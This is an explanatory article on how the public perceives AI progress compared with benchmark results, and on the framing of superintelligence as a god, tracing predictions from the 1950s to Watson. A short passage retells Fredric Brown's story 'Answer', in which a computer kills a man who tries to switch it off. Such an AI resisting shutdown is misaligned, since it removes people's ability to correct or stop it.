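# Public perceptions of AI progress and the image of superintelligence as a god

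## Perceived progress, measured progress and superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do what people do with their minds, from playing chess to proving theorems. Since the 1950s, specialists and the public have held strong views about how fast it is advancing, and some people now describe its imagined end point, a machine far cleverer than any person, as a god. How fast AI improves is a separate question from how fast people think it improves, and the two have to be measured differently. Pollsters ask people for judgements, such as whether AI is moving too fast, while researchers measure and compare systems' performance on fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks.

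In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models on a set of tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. These scores measure what the two models could do, whereas the poll measured only how people felt about the pace of development.

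Perceived progress can diverge from measured progress in either direction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press in an interview about the September poll that his main concern was job losses, including his own (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). That kind of worry can grow even if AI systems don't improve, or fade while they do. Disapproval of the pace doesn't keep people from using AI, either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that more Americans were using chatbots even as views of how fast AI is advancing leaned negative.

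Perceived progress is how fast people believe AI is improving, and the evidence for it comes from polls, press coverage and public statements. Measured progress is change in what AI systems can do, as assessed by ratings, benchmarks and timed tasks.

### AGI and superintelligence

People usually judge both kinds of progress by how close AI is to one of two goals. The nearer goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Mark Gubrud proposed an early definition in 1997. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel.

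Definitions of AGI differ on which people a system must match and at what work. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues instead require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They deliberately leave out economic value, since an iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a scale, summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), on which the levels for a general system rise from the 50th percentile of skilled adults to the 90th, then the 99th, and finally above every human.

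*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, more radically, that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and available tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to combine them. It concludes that the phrase expresses a "sociological comparison". This is a fair objection to anyone who wants a theorem about AGI, but it matters less for forecasts, which can use a rough standard as long as everyone uses the same one. In practice, people often use different standards. Someone may expect a machine to match the median person on most mental tasks by one date and to do most paid jobs well only some years later, and so give two dates for "AGI" without changing their opinion of the technology.

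Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every field. This definition derives from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He left open whether it would run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they achieve things that no individual could, they are not intellects and do much worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

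*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a more demanding standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) than Bostrom's. The system must reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because better tools would keep raising the human standard. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it. A system that beat every living scientist but lost to a whole research field would therefore be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but not by this one.

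All these definitions compare a machine with people, so none of them requires unlimited ability. A car that outruns every sprinter alive still has a top speed. No amount of intelligence will beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play on both sides ends in a draw. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence "is neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations would still constrain it. They add that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

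Some of these limits have an exact mathematical form. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as an agent's average performance across every task that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Hutter also defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that earns the highest possible score on this measure. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach its score. Even AIXI has to learn from data, and its learning efficiency is an upper limit for any other agent.

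A superintelligence could have limits and still far exceed anything people can do. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least where many systems work together. The term "superintelligence" does not specify how a machine might reach that level. One well-known hypothesis is an intelligence explosion, in which AI that can improve AI sets off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability.

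### What a god is supposed to be

Godlike framing means describing AI with the attributes or roles of a deity. To identify which attributes a speaker has borrowed, we need to know which ones theists ascribe to God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of God* reports that theists broadly agree that God is all-knowing, all-powerful, everywhere present and perfectly good, but disagree about much else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Western Concepts of God* adds the theme that God exceeds human understanding. Plotinus held in the third century that we can say only what God is not, while Aquinas, in the thirteenth, allowed partial knowledge by analogy.

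The same encyclopedia's history also describes God's roles. Augustine's God creates the world out of nothing, sustains it, and becomes incarnate in Christ to reconcile people to himself. In the seventeenth century, Lord Herbert of Cherbury reduced religion to what reason could support, but kept a God who rewards good and punishes evil. For each attribute or role, the right-hand column below gives an invented claim about AI that would borrow it.

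| Attribute or role | In classical theism | A claim about AI that would borrow it |
|---|---|---|
| All-knowing | God knows everything that it is possible to know | It will have the answer to every question |
| All-powerful | God can do anything that is logically possible | It will be able to bring about whatever it wants |
| Everywhere present | No place lies outside God's presence | It will watch and act in all places at once |
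| Perfectly good | God cannot do wrong | Its moral judgement will be beyond error |
| Beyond understanding | Human language and concepts fall short of God | No person will ever grasp its thoughts |
| Creator | God makes and sustains the universe | It will bring new worlds into being |
| Judge | God rewards the good and punishes the wicked | It will settle accounts with those who opposed it |
| Saviour | God reconciles and redeems humanity | It will deliver people from disease and death |

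Of the attributes listed, Bostrom's definition includes only knowledge, in a weakened form. The most conspicuous omission is goodness. An intellect that surpassed everyone in "general wisdom and social skills" could meet the definition whatever its aims. Genewein and colleagues observe that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, but it would still be present only in many places, not everywhere.

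Theologians do not usually claim that God can do absolutely anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* defines the term as "maximal power" and sets out the old puzzles, such as whether God could make a stone too massive for him to move. Aquinas held that God cannot make a square circle, and cannot sin, since sin is a failing. Descartes was one of the few to disagree about the circle. For Aquinas, God's limits come from logic and from God's own nature. A machine would be limited by logic too, but also by the speed of light and the supply of electricity. Calling a superintelligence omnipotent in the classical sense therefore implies that the laws of physics do not limit it.

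Some gods are less grand than this. Plato's divine craftsman works with imperfect material that he did not create, and flaws remain in the result. Aristotle's God contemplates only himself and neither knows nor cares about the world. Someone who calls a future machine "a god" may mean a limited being like Plato's, which makes the claim more modest than it sounds, or an indifferent one like Aristotle's, which makes it more alarming.

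### The evidence and its weaknesses

Opinion polls are the most direct evidence of what the public believes, but their results depend on the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 American adults, asked whether the pace of AI development was "faster than you expected". 51% said it was, and 38% said it was about as fast as they had expected. This question is about surprise, while AP-NORC's is about approval, and someone who expected this pace may still think it too fast. Neither question asks people to estimate how fast AI is developing. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, so many of these answers must be based on impressions.

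Small changes in wording may also matter. A poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* asked registered voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its development. About six in ten voters said "too quickly", close to AP-NORC's 64%, but the age patterns were opposite. Voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to find the use of AI too fast, while in the AP-NORC poll under-30s were more worried than people aged 60 or older. The change from "use" to "development", the difference between voters and adults, or the passage of time could explain this, and the published figures cannot separate the three. Comparisons between pollsters need the same caution. YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans said "too quickly" at the turn of May and June, compared with 54% in AP-NORC's September poll, but this difference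 is not good evidence that Republicans became less worried over the summer.

Surveying experts helps because they know the systems, but the problem of wording remains. Expert surveys must also choose which AI milestone to ask about, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several rival definitions. A common choice is "high-level machine intelligence", which means AI that can do the work of most occupations at least as well as an ordinary person in the job. Other definitions use scores on tests of mental ability or the effect on the whole economy. Surveys can report dates decades apart because they use different definitions.

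Benchmarks come closest to measuring AI progress, but their flaws are easy to miss. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes inflate their results by training a model on material identical or very similar to the test. They recommend rephrasing the questions, or setting similar but distinct ones, to check whether the model still scores as well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that a high score is often a poor predictor of how a system will perform in real use. Many benchmarks also lack a sound human score for comparison, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* points out, which is a problem for claims that compare AI with humans.

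Even an accurate total score can mislead, because it depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, so all of GPT-5's 57 points came from the other nine. If memory storage had counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities had shared the remaining 70 equally, the same answers would have given GPT-5 about 44% and GPT-4 21%. The gap between the two models would have shrunk from 30 points to 23. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable, and they advise publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

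For the decades before regular polling on AI, press archives are often the best evidence of public perceptions, though they record what editors thought worth printing rather than what readers believed. Newspapers tend to make progress look more sudden than it was, because a match between a champion and a machine makes the front page and the ten years of gradual improvement before it mostly do not. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite the popular press for repeating claims about AGI uncritically, as though everyone agreed on what the term meant.

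Public statements have a date and a speaker, and they are the only usable evidence of who calls superintelligence a god. But many of the speakers have a commercial interest in what they say. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions of AGI come from the companies that build the models, and that each definition tends to fit what the company's own model does best. It gives the example of Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested that some current systems may already have reached a kind of AGI and cited the coding ability of Claude, Anthropic's own model. She may be right about the coding, but a remark like hers is good evidence of what a company's president wants the public to believe and much weaker evidence of what the model can do.

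## 1950 to 1993: early predictions, disappointments and machine gods in fiction

Researchers were predicting when machines would become intelligent before the field had a name. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether someone questioning it in writing could tell it from a person. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Turing expected a computer with about 128 megabytes of memory to do well on this test by 2000, after sixty programmers had worked on the problem for fifty years. Computers had that much memory by then, but they still couldn't converse convincingly.

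### Forecasts and what became of them

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected much faster progress. They and J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, Simon gave a talk that he and Newell published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He told the audience that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints his four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Computers would also discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

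By November 1967, none of this had happened. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction took almost as long, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s that a program called EQP settled in 1996. The music prediction is harder to judge because the answer depends on which critics count.

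Simon and Newell, who knew the programs of their day as well as anyone, admitted that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, and a third played a fair game of checkers. From these few examples, they predicted a "visible future" in which machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

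The press was making larger claims by the following summer. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had designed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images by adjusting the strength of its connections when it made mistakes. Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that the world was about to witness the birth of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". On 8 July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy, which was paying for the work, expected the device to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Reporters had actually watched a large IBM computer learn, after fifty attempts, to tell left from right. Five days after that report, the same newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The machine Rosenblatt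 later built had 400 light sensors and filled a room.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a proof that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two lights is on. Interest in the approach collapsed. Today's chatbots are based on networks with many layers, trained by methods that came later. Rosenblatt's approach was therefore a good one, though the timetable printed in the Times was far too optimistic.

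Minsky had been an optimist too. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) quotes him in 1961 on a coming era "quite possibly dominated" by problem-solving machines. The statistician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, had earlier guessed that self-improving machine "oracles" would arrive in 1978 (Good, 1962).

The most famous prediction of the period may not be genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of being built it would teach itself to genius level. The article appeared on 20 November 1970 in Life, an American picture magazine with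 millions of readers.

Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach was careless (he calls Turing "Ronald"), and if Minsky was right, the line shows what Life's readers heard about AI rather than what its leading researcher believed. But other researchers were optimistic too. Many of those Darrach asked thought the forecast wishful, but a common reply was "give us 15 years", which meant 1985 and also proved wrong.

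Darrach also made the robot sound more capable than it was. He watched it roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, find a block on a platform, fetch a ramp and push the block off, and he reported that a suitably equipped version could explore the Moon for months. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum recalls that it moved "slowly and laboriously" and probably never covered a kilometre in its working life, a distance that would take less than ten minutes at the speed Darrach reported. Peter Hart, one of the builders, adds that the robot worked in half a dozen rooms of large blocks, which the team had painted so that its camera could pick out the edges. Within those rooms, it had a new ability to plan a series of actions, detect when one had gone wrong, and plan again from there.

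### Why the early methods did not scale

The early programs did best at tasks that have clear rules but that educated adults find hard, such as solving calculus problems, proving geometry theorems and completing analogy puzzles from IQ tests. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. To anyone who considered reasoning the highest form of human intelligence, machines seemed to be most of the way to matching it.

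These programs searched through possible steps, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide which to try. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, describes the main heuristics in *Allen Newell*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*. A program could compare its present position with its goal and search for a step that narrowed the gap. It could also work backward from the goal or break the problem into smaller goals.

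The number of possibilities multiplies with every step, a problem researchers call the combinatorial explosion. If each position offers *b* choices, a program that searches *d* steps ahead has *b* to the power *d* sequences to check. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. Counting each side's moves separately, searching four moves ahead gives 35⁴, or about 1.5 million sequences, and searching eight ahead gives about 2.25 trillion. Feigenbaum recalls that the largest machine the robot's builders could have bought from the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1966 performed 250,000 additions a second. Even if checking a sequence took only one addition, that machine would need six seconds to search four moves ahead and more than three months to search eight ahead. A computer a thousand times faster could search fewer than two moves further in the same time.

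Heuristics help by cutting off unpromising branches of a search, but a rule that prunes well in geometry is no use for driving a car. So a program could succeed on a small version of a problem without its makers learning much about the full-sized one. This is probably the main reason that well-informed people extrapolated so badly: the early successes were real, but they came on small problems, and the difficulty grew exponentially with size.

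Programs' lack of everyday knowledge was a separate problem that faster search could not solve. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to make a computer understand that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Newell spent much of his later career working on what the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997) calls the "limitations and inflexibilities" of his first programs.

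### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill, an eminent Cambridge authority on fluid dynamics, for a personal review of AI. He concluded that no part of the field had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion in particular. He was more favorable toward industrial automation and computer models of the brain than toward general-purpose robots. The Council published his survey with comments by four other scientists, including Donald Michie, a leader of AI research at Edinburgh. The publication became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

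John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject and cited many authors but no specific papers. McCarthy had given the field its name, so he was hardly neutral, but his complaint was reasonable as a point about how a government should take advice. It does little to defend the researchers' forecasts, because Lighthill was holding them to their own promises, and a hydrodynamicist could see as well as anyone that they had not kept them. The British government then ended support for AI at most universities. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) compares the dispute with today's argument over whether AI is a technological leap or a financial bubble.

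The United States redirected some of the money instead of cutting it. Feigenbaum recalls that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, shifted from robotics to speech understanding and "knowledge-based systems". Knowledge-based systems, also called expert systems, applied hundreds of rules that programmers had collected from specialists in fields such as medical diagnosis. Because each system covered one narrow subject, it partly avoided the explosion of possibilities and the need for common sense.

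Expert systems and a large Japanese government project to build computers that could reason revived optimism about AI in the early 1980s. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarked that little remained to be done by the standards Simon and Newell seemed to have held twenty-five years earlier. But he thought the project had very dim prospects if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

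In 1984 Roger Schank and John McDermott, two researchers who remembered the 1970s, warned at the field's main American conference that enthusiasm was again out of control. They described an "AI winter", in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, and funders would then cut research budgets. If they were right, perceived progress can affect measured progress, because laboratories with less money build fewer systems. The cuts came within a few years. Companies found that their expert systems were expensive to maintain and made absurd mistakes outside their specialities, and in 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed. According to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, most of the decade's industrial applications failed, and in 1989 the Pentagon dropped its plan for a "smart truck" that could drive itself around a battlefield.

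### Machine gods, from stories to forecasts

Fiction writers had given machines divine powers before Simon spoke in Pittsburgh. In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers link the computers of every inhabited planet into one and ask it whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now. When a man lunges to switch it off, lightning from a clear sky kills him and welds the switch in place. Brown's machine has knowledge, power and a readiness to punish, but nothing in the story suggests that it is good.

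In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), two drunken technicians in 2061 ask a giant computer whether anyone can reverse the running-down of the universe, and it answers that it lacks the data. People put the same question to its successors over trillions of years and get the same reply. The last computer works out the answer only after the stars are dead and humanity has merged with it, and it then says "Let there be light". Asimov borrows the role of creator from Genesis, but for almost the whole story his computer is a limited machine that admits it can't answer the question.

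The mathematician Norbert Wiener brought the religious theme into non-fiction with *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Labowe-Stoll's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, the book grew out of lectures on science and religion at Yale. The golem of its title is the clay servant that rabbis bring to life in Jewish legend. Wiener reversed Brown's roles, putting the engineer in the place of God and making the machine the creature. A checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer led him to ask whether a creator can play a real game against something he has made, as God seems to do with the Devil in the Book of Job. Wiener thought the sin lay with the user, who might turn automation to private profit or nuclear war as sorcerers had once misused magic.

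Labowe-Stoll goes further and argues that religious longing shaped AI from its origins. Some of her evidence is good. Minsky dismissed the idea of a soul, but he did look forward to people moving into machine bodies when their own wore out. But she also writes that Turing did not reject the "theological objection" to thinking machines. Turing wrote in his paper that he could accept no part of it, and he answered in theological terms for the sake of argument. Shaw, the third author of the Logic Theorist, gave a much more practical motive. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes him as seeing AI as a way past "the limits of operations research". The religious images are as old as the field, but they don't show that its founders were trying to build a god.

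Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned such stories into forecasts. *Mind Children* (1988) describes a robot surgeon that copies a patient's brain layer by layer into a computer, so that the person wakes up in a machine and need not die. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci later read this as a form of apocalyptic faith. To support his forecasts, Moravec estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second, and projected from the steady fall in computing costs that a supercomputer would match this by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Japan's Earth Simulator passed ten trillion in 2002, though it cost far more than he had in mind. Nobody knew how to make it think, so people could learn little from a sound hardware forecast about when intelligent machines would arrive.

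The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the same hardware trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years" and that the human era would end soon after. He expected an intelligence explosion to carry events beyond human understanding, and he called that point the Singularity. A friend had teased him that AI enthusiasts had been saying such things for thirty years, so he gave a range, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

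Vinge imagined a world of obedient superhuman machines as a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and added that he might wish to become one. He didn't expect this dream to come true, because he thought that rules strict enough to make the machines safe would also make them weaker, and competitors would build the unrestricted kind. At the end of his essay he endorsed the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension", a description that includes God's mystery but not God's goodness. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Brin (1998) applied the image to people instead and pictured our grandchildren "living almost like gods".

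March 2023 was thirty years after the symposium, and *Deep Dive*, a post that year on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the date had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. It could converse on almost any subject, but it fell far short of a well-educated adult on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. Nobody had built a superhuman intellect, and people were still running the world. Daniel Crevier, a historian of the field writing at about the same time as Vinge, had made a more modest prediction. According to *AI*, a Publishers Weekly review of his book, he expected computers to reason with common sense by about 2020. That was closer, since the chatbots of 2023 could do a good deal of everyday reasoning, though not reliably. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

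## 1997 to 2019: chess, Jeopardy! and Go

Chess gave the public an easy way to follow AI, because it had a world champion for a machine to beat and a rating scale that showed how close the machines were getting. In 1988 Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon University, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) asked in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* whether the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would be next. By then part of the team had moved to IBM, where they built Deep Blue.

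### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves, as the earliest chess programs had, but on a far larger scale. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips built only for chess. One processor explored the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other 29. These went a few moves deeper and passed their positions to the chips, which searched the last few moves and scored the position at the end of each line. The score combined about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king or a trapped piece, each with its own weight.

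In its longer searches during the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. In that time it typically searched every line to a depth of about twelve moves, counting each side's moves separately. With 35 choices at every move, there are more than three quintillion sequences of that length. Deep Blue could search that deeply because it used alpha-beta search, a standard technique for skipping moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the machine has found a move that keeps the game level and is examining another. As soon as it finds one reply that would lose it a rook, it can reject the second move without examining the other 34 replies. If the search always tries the best moves first, this halves the exponent, and a twelve-move search examines only about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, positions. Real searches never order the moves perfectly,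 but Deep Blue had enough spare capacity to follow forcing sequences, such as a series of threats, well beyond twelve moves.

Speed was only part of the improvement. After Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next year on how the program scored positions. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six again in the New York rematch in May 1997.

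Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue outplayed him so thoroughly that he resigned, but people analysing the game on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw. Three draws followed. In the sixth game he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after nineteen, losing the match 3.5–2.5. If he had drawn the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have been tied. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played better chess and that it was still unproven whether Deep Blue could beat the other top grandmasters.

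After the third game, someone asked Kasparov whether he suspected that people had intervened in Deep Blue's play. Chabris's *Brave New Chess World* reports that he said it reminded him of Diego Maradona's goal against England in 1986: "He said it was the hand of God." Maradona had punched the ball into the net without the referee noticing, so Kasparov was hinting that IBM had cheated by having a grandmaster intervene. Despite its wording, the remark is a poor example of describing AI as godlike.

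A quiet bishop move in the second game had made Kasparov suspicious, because Deep Blue chose it over an obvious way of winning material. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three, and found in the longer search that the obvious move gave Kasparov too much in return. They say it left Kasparov a chance to draw at the end because the drawing line was just beyond the depth it could search. Chabris adds that the appeals committee and almost all independent observers found no cheating.

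The press treated the match as a test of humanity's standing. Newsweek's cover called it "The Brain's Last Stand", and other articles compared a victory for Deep Blue with the discoveries of Galileo and Darwin. IBM, which competed in and sponsored the match, estimated that its free publicity was worth $500 million. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (van Gelder, 1997) pointed out that people lost to arcade games and pocket chess computers thousands of times a day, and nobody noticed any more.

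### Steady ratings and a sudden defeat

A machine that improves at a constant rate can still produce a shock like this one. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A machine with a rating lead of *d* has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a win. Suppose a machine starts 400 points behind the champion and gains 50 points a year while the champion's rating stays the same.

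| Year | Machine's rating lead | Expected score per game | Expected points from six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 4 | −200 | 24% | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 12 | +200 | 76% | 4.6 |

The climb from 24% to 76% takes eight years, with the machine improving by the same amount each year. A match makes the change look even sharper because it turns a percentage into a winner and a loser. Assuming for simplicity that no game is drawn, the machine's chance of winning a six-game match rises from about 3% to about 85% over the same period. Newspapers report the steady improvement of those eight years as one week's news.

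The historical ratings fit this picture fairly well. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the top program each year from 1984 to 2018 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard computers. The ratings rose roughly in a straight line, with no jump worth as much as ten years of ordinary progress. The only jump that stood out, in 2008, was worth four years, partly because the testers introduced faster computers then. Deep Blue was never on the list because it ran on special hardware. AI Impacts took the figures from Wikipedia without checking them, and Our World in Data (2026) has a similar series, but its compilers copied most of the values by hand from a video.

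IBM's chess machines improved by around 35 rating points a year, somewhat slower than in the example, though only a rough estimate is possible. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, when a typical grandmaster was rated about 2,500. Nine years later, Deep Blue was about level with Kasparov, who was rated 2,820.

The match results from 1996 to 2006 also suggest that chess programs overtook the best human players slowly. Kasparov's 4–2 win over Deep Blue in 1996 corresponds to a lead of about 120 rating points, and his narrow loss in 1997 to a deficit of about 60. Vladimir Kramnik, who succeeded him as champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. According to FIDE's *Garry Kasparov Post Match Press Conference* (2003), he astonished the grandmasters in the hall by accepting a draw in the last game. In 2006, ten years after Kasparov's 4–2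 win, Deep Fritz became the first program to beat a reigning champion by the same score. Matches of six or eight games are too short to measure strength precisely, and the later programs ran on much smaller computers than Deep Blue.

In 1996 Deep Blue took two points out of six from Kasparov, the best chess player in the world. Science Musings' *Deep Blue vs human self-esteem* (1996) observed that most commentators were nonetheless relieved that human brains were still superior. Kasparov likes to say that "nobody remembers" the match he won, Fortune (2018) reports.

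### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler noticed it around 1970. In his CV, Tesler gives his original wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which people usually misquote as a remark about artificial intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, in her history *Machines Who Think*, described a chorus of critics who responded to each new success by saying it was not thinking. If Tesler and McCorduck were right, perceived progress should lag behind measured progress, because people stop counting each achievement soon after it happens.

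Chess is a good test of this because some people had said beforehand what a machine champion would mean. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. A program that could, he suggested, would have general intelligence and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis recalled the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after Deep Blue had proved it wrong.

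Hofstadter had changed his mind by then. In a February 1996 article that survives as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought, but added, "Now, I realize it doesn't." This is a clear example of the AI effect, but it came fifteen months before Kasparov lost the match. Hofstadter was reacting to the previous decade's gains, so he, at least, had been following the trend. In the same article, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go, or a tax return that didn't lead to an audit.

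Other people's opinions stayed the same or rose. The philosopher John Searle, who had argued against machine thought for many years, called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk". Herbert Simon, whose 1957 prediction had been thirty years too early, was happy to call what Deep Blue did thinking, but admitted that he hadn't expected brute force to play such a large part. Kasparov was more impressed than either. In TIME's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that he first glimpsed AI in 1996, when Deep Blue offered him a pawn, which he had thought no computer would do.

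After the 1997 match, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, complained that people were rushing to deny that the machine was intelligent. The year before, he had told his own students that computers were many years from challenging the best players. He agreed that Deep Blue was far too narrow, since it could neither recognise a chess piece nor pick one up, but he rejected the argument that a blind search cannot be intelligent. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of small steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single neuron. He called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, still counted work on games among the most successful and visible results of AI research.

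So some observers decided that chess required less intelligence than they had thought, while others raised their opinion of machines. No pollster seems to have asked the same people about chess before and after the match, so it is unclear which reaction was more common. Hofstadter's reaction was reasonable. He had believed that championship chess requires general intelligence, and he gave up that belief when a machine without general intelligence reached championship level. The AI effect becomes a mistake when people use it to deny that the machine has improved at all.

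### Watson

IBM's next public challenge was Jeopardy!, an American television quiz with clues full of puns and indirect hints. In February 2011, IBM's Watson played two of the show's greatest champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. For each clue, Watson generated many candidate answers, searched a large store of text for evidence about each one, and pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best candidate was high enough. It answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities, but finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Jennings added a joke from *The Simpsons* to his final answer, welcoming "our new computer overlords".

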